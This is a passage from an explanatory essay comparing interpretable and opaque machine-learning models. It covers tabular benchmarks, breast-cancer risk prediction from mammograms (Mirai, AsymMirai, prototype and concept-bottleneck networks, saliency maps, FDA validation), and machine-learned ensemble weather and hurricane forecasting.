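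TabPFN-3.5 removed much of this weakness within months. Prior Labs trained it on artificial tables that included grouped data, and it ranked first on BeyondArena overall. Tuned conventional networks still led on grouped, temporal and large data, but TabPFN-3.5 matched the best of them on grouped and temporal tests with tables of up to 100,000 rows.

The grouped result depends on a choice Prior Labs made. BeyondArena normally removes the column that identifies each row's group, such as the hospital's name, but Prior Labs put it back for its own models on tables where outcomes vary within a group. This moved TabPFN-3.5 from sixth place to first on grouped tables of up to 100,000 rows. The company argues that the change is fair because tuned models already benefit from the groups when choosing their settings, while a foundation model has no tuning stage. That is reasonable, and a real hospital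 would know which records came from where. But without the column, TabPFN-3.5 would still be behind several older methods on these tables.

Neither study tested an EBM on these tasks, which is unfortunate because a hospital adopting a model from elsewhere might want to read it first, and a misleading pattern like the one for asthma can change from one hospital to another. The comparison by Eisenberg and colleagues is the nearest substitute because it used BeyondArena's own splits. In that comparison, the EBM matched CatBoost and was 1.4 points behind TabICLv2, the smallest gap in the four collections. But the training data was cut to 1,600 rows, so this is weak evidence about how the models would compare in practice.

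### Readable rules built on an opaque model

Eisenberg and colleagues' own method, TICL3, aims to keep the accuracy of a foundation model, TabICLv2, while making its predictions readable. It first fits a linear model to TabICLv2's predictions for the whole training table. For each new case, it uses TabICLv2's internal representation to find the 400 most similar training rows, then fits a second linear model to the first model's errors on those rows. The sum of the two models is a linear formula for that case.

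Suppose the first model adds 4 percentage points of default risk per missed payment and the correction for borrowers like this applicant adds 3, so the applicant's formula adds 7. Those 7 points are part of the score calculation, unlike the coefficients in a LIME explanation.

TICL3 was 1.1 points less accurate than TabICLv2 on average over the 386 tests and beat CatBoost on 266 of them. On this evidence, it closes about two thirds of the accuracy gap between the EBM and TabICLv2.

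But the applicant can't find out why the foundation model considered those 400 borrowers similar to her. An input could have a coefficient of zero in her formula and still have affected the result by changing which borrowers the model selected. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge this, and warn that a small change in a case can change which neighbours are selected and greatly alter the explanation. Since every applicant gets a different formula, a regulator can't read the whole model in advance, as doctors could with the pneumonia curves.

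One of their experiments shows how much accuracy depends on the opaque part. On ten data sets, the shared linear model alone was right 76.1% of the time. Adding the local corrections, which use neighbours that the foundation model chose, raised this to 89.9%. The shared model is the only part that a person could check once and then rely on for everybody.

TICL3's formulas are also an imperfect guide to what matters in the data. The researchers tested each method on four artificial tasks where they knew which inputs had produced each answer, and scored it from 0 to 1 on how well it identified those inputs. TICL3 averaged 0.54, more than the other interpretable models they tested, while LIME, an ordinary post-hoc explanation method, averaged 0.71 when applied to TabICLv2. A TICL3 formula shows exactly how the model made its prediction, but in these tasks it revealed less than LIME about which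 inputs had produced the answer.

KernelICL, an earlier method, explains a prediction by pointing to past cases. It also takes its measure of similarity from a foundation model, and one version bases each prediction only on the 20 nearest training rows. A bank could show a refused applicant 20 earlier borrowers and how many of them defaulted. Without a formula, she couldn't tell how much her missed payments had counted, and, as with TICL3, she wouldn't know why those borrowers were chosen. In tests by Eisenberg and colleagues, this version was 0.8 to 4.7 points less accurate than TabICLv2, depending on the collection, and it did worse than the EBM on CC-18.

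Both methods make the last step readable but leave the measure of similarity opaque. That may be enough for a lender who has to give reasons for each refusal. It would not have helped the pneumonia team much, because they needed to find unknown mistakes before anyone used the model.

### What is left of the claim about noisy data

Rudin's claim covers only tables with noisy outcomes, but the benchmarks also include tables where a good enough model can be right almost every time. None of the studies above separates its data sets by noise, so their averages can't show whether the claim is true.

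On at least one noisy problem, she still seems to be right. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compared an EBM with nine other models at detecting heart disease from answers to a health survey. In one of the main comparisons, the EBM scored 0.8430, CatBoost 0.8439 and the foundation model TabICL 0.8440. The researchers had decided beforehand that differences below 0.005 would not matter, and the EBM was within that margin of every competitor. The EBM made predictions for 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while TabICL needed about 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

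The way foundation models are trained may also limit them on this kind of problem. Cheng and colleagues discard artificial tables whose outcomes are too hard to predict, and warn that their model may therefore do worse on real data with weak signals. If other developers filter their tables in the same way, the current leading models have had little training on problems like predicting reoffending. A developer could then reduce the range of problems on which an EBM loses little accuracy just by changing the training data, as Prior Labs did for grouped tables.

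Better opaque models can widen the gap on noisy data too. In the earlier example, where chance flips 30% of outcomes, the opaque model led by 2.4 points. If a new opaque model cut the noise-free error from 4% to 2%, the lead would grow to 3.2 points. The gap didn't widen on the heart survey, probably because the EBM's predictions were already nearly as accurate as the survey answers allow.

It is also hard to guess which tables are too noisy for complex models to help. One of the two nearly solved data sets that Prior Labs mentions is about which Polish companies will go bankrupt. The best models reach an AUC above 0.997 on it, even though bankruptcy sounds as hard to predict as loan repayment. Either the companies' accounts really are that predictive, or some column gives the answer away, a fault known as target leakage.

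The claim that there is "no trade-off" on tables in general was defensible in 2024 but no longer is, because the best opaque models have improved and the best interpretable ones have not kept up. For noisy tables it remains a good first guess that needs checking each time. The check is now quick, because TabPFN-3.5 needs no tuning and takes about two seconds per thousand rows on a graphics processor, while tuning LightGBM takes about seven minutes. A hospital can run TabPFN-3.5 and an EBM on its own records and see how many patients the difference amounts to. If the foundation model is clearly better, the records contain a pattern the EBM missed, and the hospital can look for it before deciding which model to use.

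## Breast cancer risk from mammograms: interpretable image models

Each input to the pneumonia model, such as the patient's age, had a meaning of its own. A mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, is a grid of millions of brightness values that mean nothing individually. If the patient stands a centimetre further to the left, almost every value changes even though her breast has not. An additive model could fit a curve for the pixel in row 1,200 and column 800, but a radiologist would learn nothing from a plot of it.

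Image models therefore have to learn their own inputs. A *convolutional neural network* slides small filters across the image and records how strongly each patch matches each filter. Early layers pick out edges and bright spots, and later layers combine these into larger patterns, called *features*. The network learns its filters during training, so the features have no names, and many do not match anything a person would look for.

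### Mirai and AsymMirai

Mirai, which Adam Yala and colleagues published in 2021, uses a screening mammogram to estimate a woman's risk of breast cancer over periods of one to five years. Screening produces four images, two of each breast from different angles. Mirai runs each image through a convolutional network, and a transformer, a second complex network, then combines the features from all four in a way that nobody can follow.

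Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024), in *AsymMirai*, kept Mirai's first stage and replaced the rest with a measurement of how much the two breasts differ. Rudin was one of the researchers. The replacement works as follows:

1. The convolutional network turns each image into a coarse grid, with a list of feature values at each position.
2. The program flips the right breast's grid so that it lines up with the left's.
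3. At each position, it subtracts one list from the other and measures the size of the difference.
4. It finds the small window, covering a twenty-fifth of the image, where the difference is greatest.
5. It averages the results from the two angles to get a risk score.

*VMRA-MaR* (2025), which describes a later model that borrows this design, gives the formula for the third step. If L and R are the left and flipped right feature values at one position, and c runs over the features, the difference is

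$$D = \sqrt{\sum_c (L_c - R_c)^2}$$

With only two features, if the values are 3 and 1 on the left and 0 and 5 on the right, the differences are 3 and 4, and the distance is √(9 + 16) = 5.

A radiologist can see the chosen window as a red box on the mammogram. The box shows where the breasts differ most, but not what kind of difference the network found, because the features are still opaque. AsymMirai is therefore only partly interpretable, much like the methods that build readable formulas on top of a tabular foundation model.

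Donnelly and colleagues trained AsymMirai on mammograms from Emory University's hospitals and compared it with Mirai on 16,314 other Emory patients, 236 of whom developed cancer. Fewer patients were followed long enough to test predictions for later years.

| Years ahead | Patients | Mirai AUC | AsymMirai AUC | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16,314 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 10,523 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.05 |
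| 3 | 8,408 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 6,807 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 5,419 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.05 |

The one-year figures are the least informative, because some cancers diagnosed within a year were probably already visible on the mammogram. Mirai is quite good at detecting existing cancers, with an AUC of 0.88 in *Comparison of Artificial Intelligence Detection and Short-Term Breast Cancer Risk Models*, although its developers did not intend it for that.

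Donnelly and colleagues found a significant difference between the two models' performance at every horizon, using tests that accounted for both models scoring the same women. They still call the performance similar and point out that the confidence intervals overlap. In a thousand pairs of one woman who develops cancer within five years and one who does not, AsymMirai ranks about 50 more pairs wrongly than Mirai.

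That is a large loss for this task. The review *AI image analysis as the basis for risk-stratified screening* describes a study in which Mirai had a five-year AUC of 0.67, against 0.61 for Tyrer-Cuzick, a standard clinical model that uses facts such as family history. That study had different patients, so the comparison is rough, but replacing the transformer seems to lose most of Mirai's advantage over Tyrer-Cuzick.

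At five years, the loss was also larger for African American women (0.07, from 0.68 to 0.61) than for white women (0.04, from 0.74 to 0.70). Donnelly and colleagues attribute AsymMirai's weaker results for African American women to the part it shares with Mirai, which was trained on data that were less than 4% African American. That explains why both models do worse for these women, but not why the loss is larger for them. The confidence intervals are wide enough that the extra loss could be due to chance.

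Opaque models have improved since. *SideAge-RiskNet* (2026) reports that its model beat the released versions of both Mirai and AsymMirai at all five horizons in two patient groups, one from Emory. Another model, which reads a woman's earlier mammograms as well as her current ones, reached a five-year AUC of 0.78 in British Columbia's screening programme, according to *Validation of a Dynamic Risk Prediction Model Incorporating Prior Mammograms*. On the interpretable side, *Mammo-FM* (2025) rebuilds AsymMirai on a newer image network and trains it partly to imitate Mirai's scores.

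### What AsymMirai suggests about Mirai

The idea for AsymMirai came from an accidental finding. Donnelly and colleagues wanted to run Mirai on public data with images of only one breast, so they used a mirror image as the other. Mirai rated every patient low-risk. They then took complete examinations and replaced one breast with a mirror image of the other. Mirai again predicted low risk, even for women with visible lesions that needed attention. So Mirai depends heavily on differences between the two breasts.

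It is harder to tell how heavily Mirai relies on asymmetry. The two models' scores had a correlation of about 0.7, so a straight-line relationship accounts for about half of the variation, and some of that agreement must come from the network they share. Perfectly symmetrical breasts also do not occur in real patients, so Mirai's behaviour on them may be a poor guide to how it weighs ordinary asymmetry. Donnelly and colleagues accept that they cannot explain Mirai's decision when the two models disagree.

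The red boxes revealed some of AsymMirai's mistakes. For one woman, the box marked a difference that appeared only because one image left out her implant. For another, it marked a false asymmetry created by poor positioning. Mirai correctly rated the first woman low-risk but put the second in the top fifth for risk, and its score did not show why. A radiologist who saw AsymMirai's box could have discounted the warning. However, the researchers chose these examples and did not test whether radiologists would catch such errors. The experiments with apartment prices and biased diagnoses suggest that many would miss them.

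The study reports a three-year AUC of 0.92 for 183 women in whom the box stayed in nearly the same place from one screening to the next. I would not put much weight on this figure. Most of these women's breasts had not changed, and only 0.9% of the group developed cancer, compared with 2.6% of all patients. The researchers also chose their definition of "nearly the same place" after seeing where the AUC rose. *VMRA-MaR* gives more weight to an asymmetry that stays in place, on the assumption that it signals persistent abnormality. That may be sensible for a large asymmetry, but the Emory data do not support it as a general rule.

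### Prototypes and named concepts

AsymMirai relies on a hypothesis about breasts. Researchers have also developed two general designs for interpretable image models and first tested them largely on photographs of birds.

A *prototype network* justifies its answer by pointing to similar pictures. Chaofan Chen, Oscar Li and colleagues introduced the best-known version, ProtoPNet, in *This Looks Like That*, in 2019. To name a bird's species, it divides the photograph into a grid of patches and describes each by a list of features. It has also learned ten prototypes for each of 200 species, each of them a list of the same length. For every prototype, it finds the closest patch in the photograph and converts the distance d between the two lists into a similarity:

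$$\text{similarity} = \ln\frac{d^2 + 1}{d^2 + \varepsilon}$$

Here ε is a tiny constant that keeps the result finite. If ε is 0.0001, a squared distance of 0.01 gives a similarity of 4.6, while a squared distance of 1 gives 0.7. The network multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds the products to get a score for each species.

During training, the program repeatedly replaces each prototype with the most similar patch from a training photograph of the prototype's species. It can then show that a bird's head looks like the head of a sparrow in a training photograph, and how many points that similarity added to the score. Depending on the underlying network, ProtoPNet was between 3.5 percentage points less accurate and about 3 percentage points more accurate than the same network without prototypes.

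Those similarities exist in the network's features, and people may not see them. In *This Looks Like That... Does It?* (2021), Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues made a prototype of a bird's head match a bird's belly by adding noise too faint to notice. Ordinary image compression, which barely changes how a photograph looks, also changed the similarities. In *HIVE* (2022), Kim, Meister and colleagues found that people shown the matched patches often judged their similarity differently from the network. The explanations also led people to trust wrong predictions.

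A *concept bottleneck* model first predicts named features, then predicts the outcome from those alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues set out the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* in 2020, using knee X-rays among other images. One network estimates ten findings that radiologists already record, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint. A small second model turns those ten numbers into an arthritis grade from 0 to 4. A doctor who sees that the network has wrongly reported a bone spur can correct that number and get a new grade. Replacing two of the predicted findings with the true ones reduced the typical error from over 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3.

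The bottleneck model was no less accurate than an ordinary network at grading knees, with a typical error of 0.42 of a grade compared with 0.44. On birds, where it used 112 concepts such as wing colour, the most accurate bottleneck got the species wrong 20% of the time, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network. When the researchers trained the two stages separately, so that the first learned only to recognise the concepts, the error rose to 24%.

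The better result with joint training may come partly from *leakage*. The first stage outputs probabilities, which can carry information beyond the concept itself. If a network reports a 91% chance of a bone spur for men and 93% for women, a person would read both as "probably a spur", but the second stage can recover the patient's sex from the difference. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues trained a bottleneck on two concepts, whether a handwritten digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5. On images with no 4s or 5s, its second stage could still tell odd digits from even ones better than chance, even though both concepts were false for every image. Rounding each concept to yes or no blocks most leakage, but accuracy falls if the list of concepts leaves out something that matters.

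Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues combined the two designs for mammograms in 2021, in *A Case-Based Interpretable Deep Learning Model for Classification of Mass Lesions in Digital Mammography*. Their network compares the edge of a lump with prototypes of smooth, blurred and spiky edges, then predicts from the type of edge whether the lump is malignant. Radiologists marked the relevant areas on some of the training images, which kept the prototypes off healthy tissue. The researchers found that the network classified edges at least as accurately as a black box trained on the same set of just over a thousand images.

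Classifying a visible lump suits these designs because radiologists already know what to look for. Predicting cancer years ahead suits them less well, since much of Mirai's value lies in signs that radiologists have no names for. A bottleneck limited to the known signs would discard the rest. AsymMirai gets around this by using one broad concept, difference between the breasts, but calcium deposits, implants and poor positioning can all raise its score. The name of the concept tells the reader less than it seems to. (Researchers have since built concept bottlenecks into language models as well.)

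### Saliency maps and the sanity checks

Most hospitals that want an explanation from an image model get a *saliency map*, a post-hoc picture that highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered. The simplest kind calculates how much the model's score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. Another common kind, Grad-CAM, uses the grid of features in a late layer to produce a blurry patch of colour over the image. Neither method requires changing the model, so using one doesn't reduce its accuracy.

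In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested in 2018 whether saliency maps depend on the model. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting from the output. This destroys what the network learned, so a map that explains its reasoning should change drastically. Simple gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed, but guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM produced almost the same maps as before. Those two methods were mostly tracing outlines in the photograph, which look like an explanation because they follow the shapes of objects.

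Grad-CAM passed the check in this paper, but people often cite the paper as if every saliency map had failed. Donnelly and colleagues, for example, cite it and two other papers for the statement that Grad-CAM is unreliable. Passing does not prove much, though, because the check can detect a map that ignores the model but cannot show that a map is correct.

Later studies supported parts of the result and questioned others. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) explained the failures mathematically by showing that several methods that modify the gradient calculation lose almost all information from the later layers. In 2023, Binder, Weber and colleagues argued that the check itself should not be used to rank methods. They showed that randomising the top layers leaves many strong signals from lower layers in place, so a map may be right to stay similar.

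Saliency methods have done poorly in tests on medical images. In 2021, Arun, Gaw and colleagues tested eight of them on chest X-rays, and each failed at least one criterion, such as locating the disease or producing similar maps after the model was retrained. In 2022, Saporta, Gui and colleagues found that Grad-CAM generally located disease better than six other methods, but all seven did worse than radiologists.

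Even an accurate map shows only which parts of the image the model used. Rudin illustrates this with a photograph of a husky, for which the maps of the evidence for "husky" and for "flute" look much alike. *SideAge-RiskNet* includes maps that highlight the breast that later develops cancer more than the other one, which is some evidence that the model uses the right part of the image. The maps also concentrate on small high-contrast structures, but an edge detector would highlight those too. *Revealing Mammographic Phenotypes in Deep Learning Breast Cancer Risk Models* (2026) tries to explain more about Mirai by searching for patterns that recur across many patients and measuring how each is associated with the predicted risk.

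### Validation instead of explanation

Some scholars think medicine should stop asking for explanations. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argued that doctors have always relied on treatments they could not explain. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and nobody fully understands why lithium helps people with bipolar disorder. Many treatments based on plausible theories, on the other hand, turned out to be useless or harmful. London concluded that evidence of a system's accuracy at a specific task protects patients better than an account of how it works. Geoffrey Hinton's thought experiment about an opaque robot surgeon with a higher cure rate than a human surgeon relies on the same intuition.

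Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam reached a similar view in their 2021 article, *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, based on the failures of saliency maps and related methods. They argue that doctors cannot use these methods to decide whether to trust a prediction about an individual patient. When a map highlights part of a lung, the doctor still has to guess which feature there influenced the prediction, and people tend to assume it was the one they would have looked for themselves. They recommend validating models thoroughly in many populations and using explanations mainly as a tool for developers and auditors.

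American regulation of breast cancer risk models already works this way. On 30 May, the FDA (2025), which regulates medical devices in the United States, authorised Allix5, a program from Clairity that predicts five-year risk from a mammogram. The order also sets conditions for later programs of the same type, none of which requires a reason for an individual score. A manufacturer must test the program on patients whose data were not used to develop it, and report results by hospital, demographic group and type of machine. Predicted risks must match observed rates, so that about 3% of women with a predicted risk of 3% develop cancer. Scores must stay stable when the patient's position varies, and the manufacturer must keep monitoring performance after sales begin.

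Innolitics' *Allix5*, a summary of the FDA's record, gives an AUC of 0.70 on 77,511 examinations, against a goal of 0.64. AsymMirai's five-year AUC at Emory was 0.66, so a partly interpretable model might be close to meeting such a goal, although the lower end of its confidence interval was 0.63. In November 2026 the FDA also cleared DeepHealth's Mammo Risk, which Hall (2026), in *Mammography News*, describes as reportedly the first such program to cover both 3D and ordinary mammograms. iCAD's ProFound AI Risk has a European CE mark and a Canadian licence.

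Validating a model and explaining it can sometimes reveal the same problem. AsymMirai's red boxes showed that implants and poor positioning could distort its predictions. Allix5's testing did not demonstrate that it works for women with implants, and the FDA requires a check on positioning. But a manufacturer can only test for problems that somebody has thought of, and looking at a model's reasoning can suggest new ones.

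Rudin accepts most of Ghassemi and colleagues' criticism of post-hoc explanations but draws the opposite conclusion. She argues that if explanations of black boxes are unreliable, hospitals should use models that need no separate explanation. She does not think validation is enough, because the test data can share the faults of the training data, as the pneumonia records did. London's comparison with drugs is also limited, because a drug trial randomises patients and measures whether those who took the drug did better. The study behind Allix5 used old records to check whether the predictions came true, so it did not measure whether women benefit when doctors act on them.

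Her alternative is weaker here because it requires an interpretable model, and the closest one, AsymMirai, is less accurate than Mirai and still partly opaque. The case for relying on validation alone seems strong when a program only decides who gets attention sooner. *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow* describes a hospital that used Mirai to pick out the riskiest tenth of women for a faster process, without letting the scores affect how radiologists read the images. A woman wrongly left out of that group would have the ordinary wait. A low score that persuaded a woman to skip screening would be much more dangerous, so a reason she could check would be more valuable.

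Validation also has to be done well, and its results vary with the patients and machines. An earlier test of Mirai at Emory included mammograms that doctors ordered because they suspected a problem. When Donnelly and colleagues removed these, Mirai's five-year AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.71, as large a drop as in going from Mirai to AsymMirai. In *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk*, a study of Mexican women, Mirai scored only 0.63 on a measure similar to the AUC. On images from one manufacturer's machines it scored 0.55, barely better than chance, though with a wide margin of error.

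A hospital therefore needs results for its own machines, but may not be able to get them. *Performance of breast cancer risk prediction algorithms across mammography systems* compared Mirai with models from iCAD, ScreenPoint and Google on British screening data. Under an agreement with the companies, the study identifies the four models only as DL-1 to DL-4, so a hospital cannot tell from it which one to buy.

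## Weather forecasts: why a random system can beat a deterministic one

A weather service can validate an opaque model far more thoroughly than a hospital can, because it learns within days whether its forecasts were right, for thousands of places at once. A hospital that uses a model like Mirai may wait five years to check a prediction. Weather services have also deliberately used randomness for about three decades, and their records show what it adds.

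Three kinds of system now make global forecasts. The first, a *physics simulation*, starts from an estimate of the current weather and approximately solves the equations that govern the atmosphere. A single run gives one forecast. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) also runs its simulation 50 times from slightly different starting conditions, with random changes to the calculation. Forecasters call the set of runs an *ensemble* and each run a *member*. If a storm hits a town in ten of the 50 members, the forecast probability of a storm there is 20%.

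A *deterministic learned model* is a neural network trained on decades of past weather. It takes in the recent state of the atmosphere and predicts the state a few hours later. Feeding each prediction back in extends the forecast. ECMWF's version, AIFS Single, went into operation in February 2025. A *sampling* model, such as Google DeepMind's GenCast or ECMWF's AIFS ENS, is a similar network that also takes in random numbers, so each run gives a different possible future.

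People can read the equations in a physics simulation, although nobody could follow a whole run by hand. Nobody can read the deterministic network or the sampling network in that way, so switching from the first to the second adds randomness without making the system noticeably more opaque.

### Why one forecast can be the wrong answer

Suppose a storm will pass either 100 km to the left of a lighthouse or 100 km to the right, with equal chance. A forecaster has to name a single position, x km to the right of the lighthouse, and pays a penalty equal to the square of the error. The expected penalty is

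$$\tfrac{1}{2}(x-100)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(x+100)^2 = x^2 + 10{,}000$$

This is lowest when x is 0, so the forecast with the least squared error places the storm over the lighthouse, where it never goes. Forecasting left or right describes a path the storm could take, but doubles the penalty to 20,000.

Developers trained the first generation of machine-learned weather models to minimize squared error. *AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) explains that a sharply defined storm forecast in the wrong place incurs a "double penalty", once for predicting a storm where there is none and once for missing the real one. The network reduces this penalty by weakening and blurring the storm, and does so more the further ahead it forecasts. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) acknowledges this smoothing in models trained this way, including AIFS Single.

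Averaging also distorts quantities that people calculate from the forecast, such as wind speed. If a wind of 20 metres per second is equally likely to blow from the west or the east, the average wind is zero, even though the wind will be strong either way. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023) found in *GenCast* that GraphCast, a leading deterministic model, badly underestimated wind speeds, and they attributed the error to this averaging.

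### How to score an ensemble

Forecasters commonly score ensembles with the *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS. For an ensemble with N members x₁ to x_N and a true outcome y, it is

$$\text{CRPS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}|x_i - y| \;-\; \frac{1}{2N^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|x_i - x_j|$$

Lower scores are better. The first term is the average distance between the members and the truth. The second, which is subtracted, is half the average distance between the members, so it partly offsets the effect of spread on the first term. Too much spread still worsens the score because it increases the first term by more than the second. The table applies the formula to the storm, averaging over its two possible paths.

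| Forecast | Average distance from the truth | Credit for spread | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle only | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Right only | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| One member left, one right | 100 | 50 | 50 |

The two-member ensemble halves the score, even though it contains no extra information about which way the storm will turn. It doesn't need randomness either, since a program that always printed "left" and "right" would score the same. A single random draw scores 100 on average, the same as forecasting the middle. With N random draws, the average score is 50 + 50/N, which is 75 for two members and 51 for fifty.

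So the benefit comes from showing the range of possibilities, and random sampling is one way to produce that range. When a storm has only two possible paths, a forecast can list both with their probabilities. But each time step of a GenCast forecast contains about 87 million numbers, which have too many plausible combinations for any program to list with their probabilities, though a program can draw 50 of them at random.

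### How GenCast draws a forecast

Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning*, describe GenCast as a *diffusion* model, the same type of network that generates many AI images. It starts from the current weather and the weather 12 hours earlier, and proceeds as follows:

1. Fill a global grid with random noise.
2. Give the network this grid and the two weather states, and have it estimate the change in the weather over the next 12 hours.
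3. Move the grid part of the way towards that estimate, leaving a little less noise.
4. Repeat until no noise is left, which takes 20 rounds.
5. Add the resulting change to the current weather to get the weather 12 hours ahead.
6. Start again from there with fresh noise. Thirty repetitions make a 15-day forecast.

Each 12-hour step requires 39 calls to the network, so one member of 30 steps requires 1,170 calls. This takes about eight minutes on one of Google's AI chips. Different noise produces a different member.

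The researchers took 40 years of weather, added noise to the real 12-hour changes, and trained the network to recover those changes with the least squared error. The network builds its forecast in repeated steps, which prevents the blur that squared error would otherwise cause. In the storm example, suppose that early in the process the noise has a standard deviation of 200 km and the noisy position is 50 km to the right. This is weak evidence, so the guess with the least squared error is only 12 km to the right. Later, the standard deviation is down to 50 km. If the noisy position is still 50 km to the right, a storm on the left is very unlikely, because the noise would have had to shift it by 150 km. The best guess is now 96 km to the right. Chance determines which side the forecast favours at first, and the later steps sharpen it into one definite storm.

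### Sampling with one call per step

AIFS ENS and Google DeepMind's FGN (functional generative network) put the noise inside the network, where it changes how the layers process the weather. One call to the network then produces a whole time step. During training, the network makes two forecasts from the same starting point with different noise, and the CRPS compares the pair with what happened. If the noise had no effect, the two forecasts would be identical and would earn no credit for spread, so training pushes the network to vary its forecasts where the weather is uncertain.

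With only two members, the plain CRPS gives too little credit for spread. Both teams therefore use a "fair" version, which divides the second term by 2N(N − 1) instead of 2N². But if one member of a pair is exactly right, the fair score is zero however wrong the other is. To prevent this, Lang and colleagues mixed in 5% of the plain score.

Scoring each place separately creates another problem. A model could give every town the right odds and still draw half a storm on the left path and half on the right. In *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) suggest that FGN avoids this because all the randomness in a time step comes from just 32 random numbers that each affect the whole globe, so places tend to vary together. They consider this explanation likely but say the design doesn't guarantee the result. FGN beat GenCast in 99.9% of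 comparisons when they scored averages over whole regions, which supports the explanation.

FGN also combines four separately trained networks to reflect uncertainty about the model as well as the weather. It generates each ensemble member in less than a minute, an eighth of the time GenCast takes, although each of its networks is about three times as large as GenCast's.

### How accurate the sampling models are

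GenCast was the first learned model to clearly beat ECMWF's physics ensemble. Price and colleagues compared the two on the weather of 2019, using 50 members from each. They tested 1,320 combinations of variable, height and number of days ahead, such as temperature near the ground five days ahead. GenCast had a significantly lower CRPS on 97.2% of them.

That result combines the effects of learning and sampling. To separate them, the researchers trained a deterministic model with the same architecture and made an ensemble by adding noise to its starting conditions. This ensemble matched or beat the physics ensemble on 82% of the targets, so much of GenCast's success came from learning. GenCast beat the deterministic model's ensemble on 99% of the targets. The members of that ensemble were blurred and too similar to each other, which made its forecasts overconfident. Both ensembles used randomness,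 so the test shows that it matters where the noise is added. Adding it to the starting conditions could not correct a network that had learned to predict averages.

Newer systems have overtaken GenCast. On 2023 weather, FGN had a lower CRPS than GenCast on 99.9% of targets, by an average of 6.5%. ArchesWeatherGen starts from a deterministic forecast and uses a relative of diffusion to turn it into realistic samples. Couairon, Singh and colleagues (2026) report in *ArchesWeatherGen* that it beats ECMWF's physics ensemble on all the main variables of a standard benchmark, and NeuralGCM on all but one. NeuralGCM keeps the equations for large-scale air movement and learns the rest, so of the learned models here, it comes closest to being partly readable.

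These were research tests on past weather. ECMWF put AIFS ENS into daily operation on 1 July 2025, alongside the physics ensemble. Haiden and Chevallier, in *Forecast performance 2025*, report that both AIFS models beat their physics counterparts on most measures, typically with 5–15% less error several days ahead. For rain and snow the gain was about 10%, equivalent to an extra half day to a day of warning. On most of these measures, then, an unreadable network forecasts more accurately than written equations. It also needs less computing. ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS* puts the run time at under a minute on a single graphics processor.

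The physics ensemble is still better at some things. Lang and Magnusson, in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, found it more accurate at high altitudes and for wind near the ground, though ECMWF's advisory committee later judged AIFS better for surface wind, especially over Europe. In April 2025, Storm Hans dropped as much as 446 mm of rain on parts of the southern Alps in 24 hours. Both ensembles gave early warning of an extreme event, but both underestimated the rain. AIFS ENS underestimated it more, probably because its grid points are about 30 km apart, compared with about 9 km for the physics model. ECMWF replaced AIFS ENS with a second version on 12 May 2026. *Implementation of AIFS v2*, by Clare, Hahner and colleagues, describes additions that include ocean waves.

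### Hurricanes

Hurricane forecasters used to need two kinds of models. Global models were best at predicting a storm's track, while regional models, with much finer grids, were better at predicting its strength. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, *Nature*, August 2026) describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a single model that predicts both. It is a version of FGN trained on global weather and the records of nearly 5,000 past cyclones.

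For storms in 2023 and 2024, the average of its ensemble members was closest to the real track at every lead time. The table shows the errors for forecasts made five days ahead.

| Model | Average track error |
|---|---|
| WeatherNext Cyclones | 230 km |
| GenCast | 335 km |
| ECMWF's physics ensemble | 370 km |

The physics ensemble's error is already 230 km about 3.75 days ahead, so the new model gives roughly 30 hours more warning at the same accuracy. Three days ahead, its wind-speed forecasts were also 3.75 knots more accurate than those of HAFS, an American regional model built for this purpose. Earlier learned models had been weak at forecasting cyclone intensity. Haiden and Chevallier report that AIFS makes cyclones too weak, and Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, call the tendency persistent.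 Coarse global data smooth away a storm's strongest winds, so a network trained only on them has no examples of the true peaks, which the new model got from cyclone records.

Speed allows larger ensembles, which matter most for unlikely disasters. If precautions cost a hundredth of the damage they would prevent, they are worth taking whenever the chance of the disaster exceeds 1%. The smallest nonzero probability an ensemble of 50 can give is 2%, so it can't measure a 1% chance. About 60% of the time, none of its members will show a 1% event, while this almost never happens with an ensemble of 1,000. Alet and colleagues found that for precautions costing a thousandth of the loss, a 1,000-member forecast made seven days ahead was worth more than a 50-member forecast made five days ahead.

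The US National Hurricane Center began using Google DeepMind's model in 2025. *WeatherNext* (Google DeepMind, 2026) credits the model with helping the centre to predict Hurricane Melissa's rapid strengthening before the storm hit Jamaica that year. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that in 2026 the model's track forecasts were the most accurate of any public guidance in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. Up to 6 September, they beat the centre's official track forecasts by as much as 30% at five days, and the model's forecasts of storm strength were about as accurate as the centre's. The figures came from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the centre and a co-author of the *Nature* paper, but anyone can check them by comparing archived forecasts with where the storms went.

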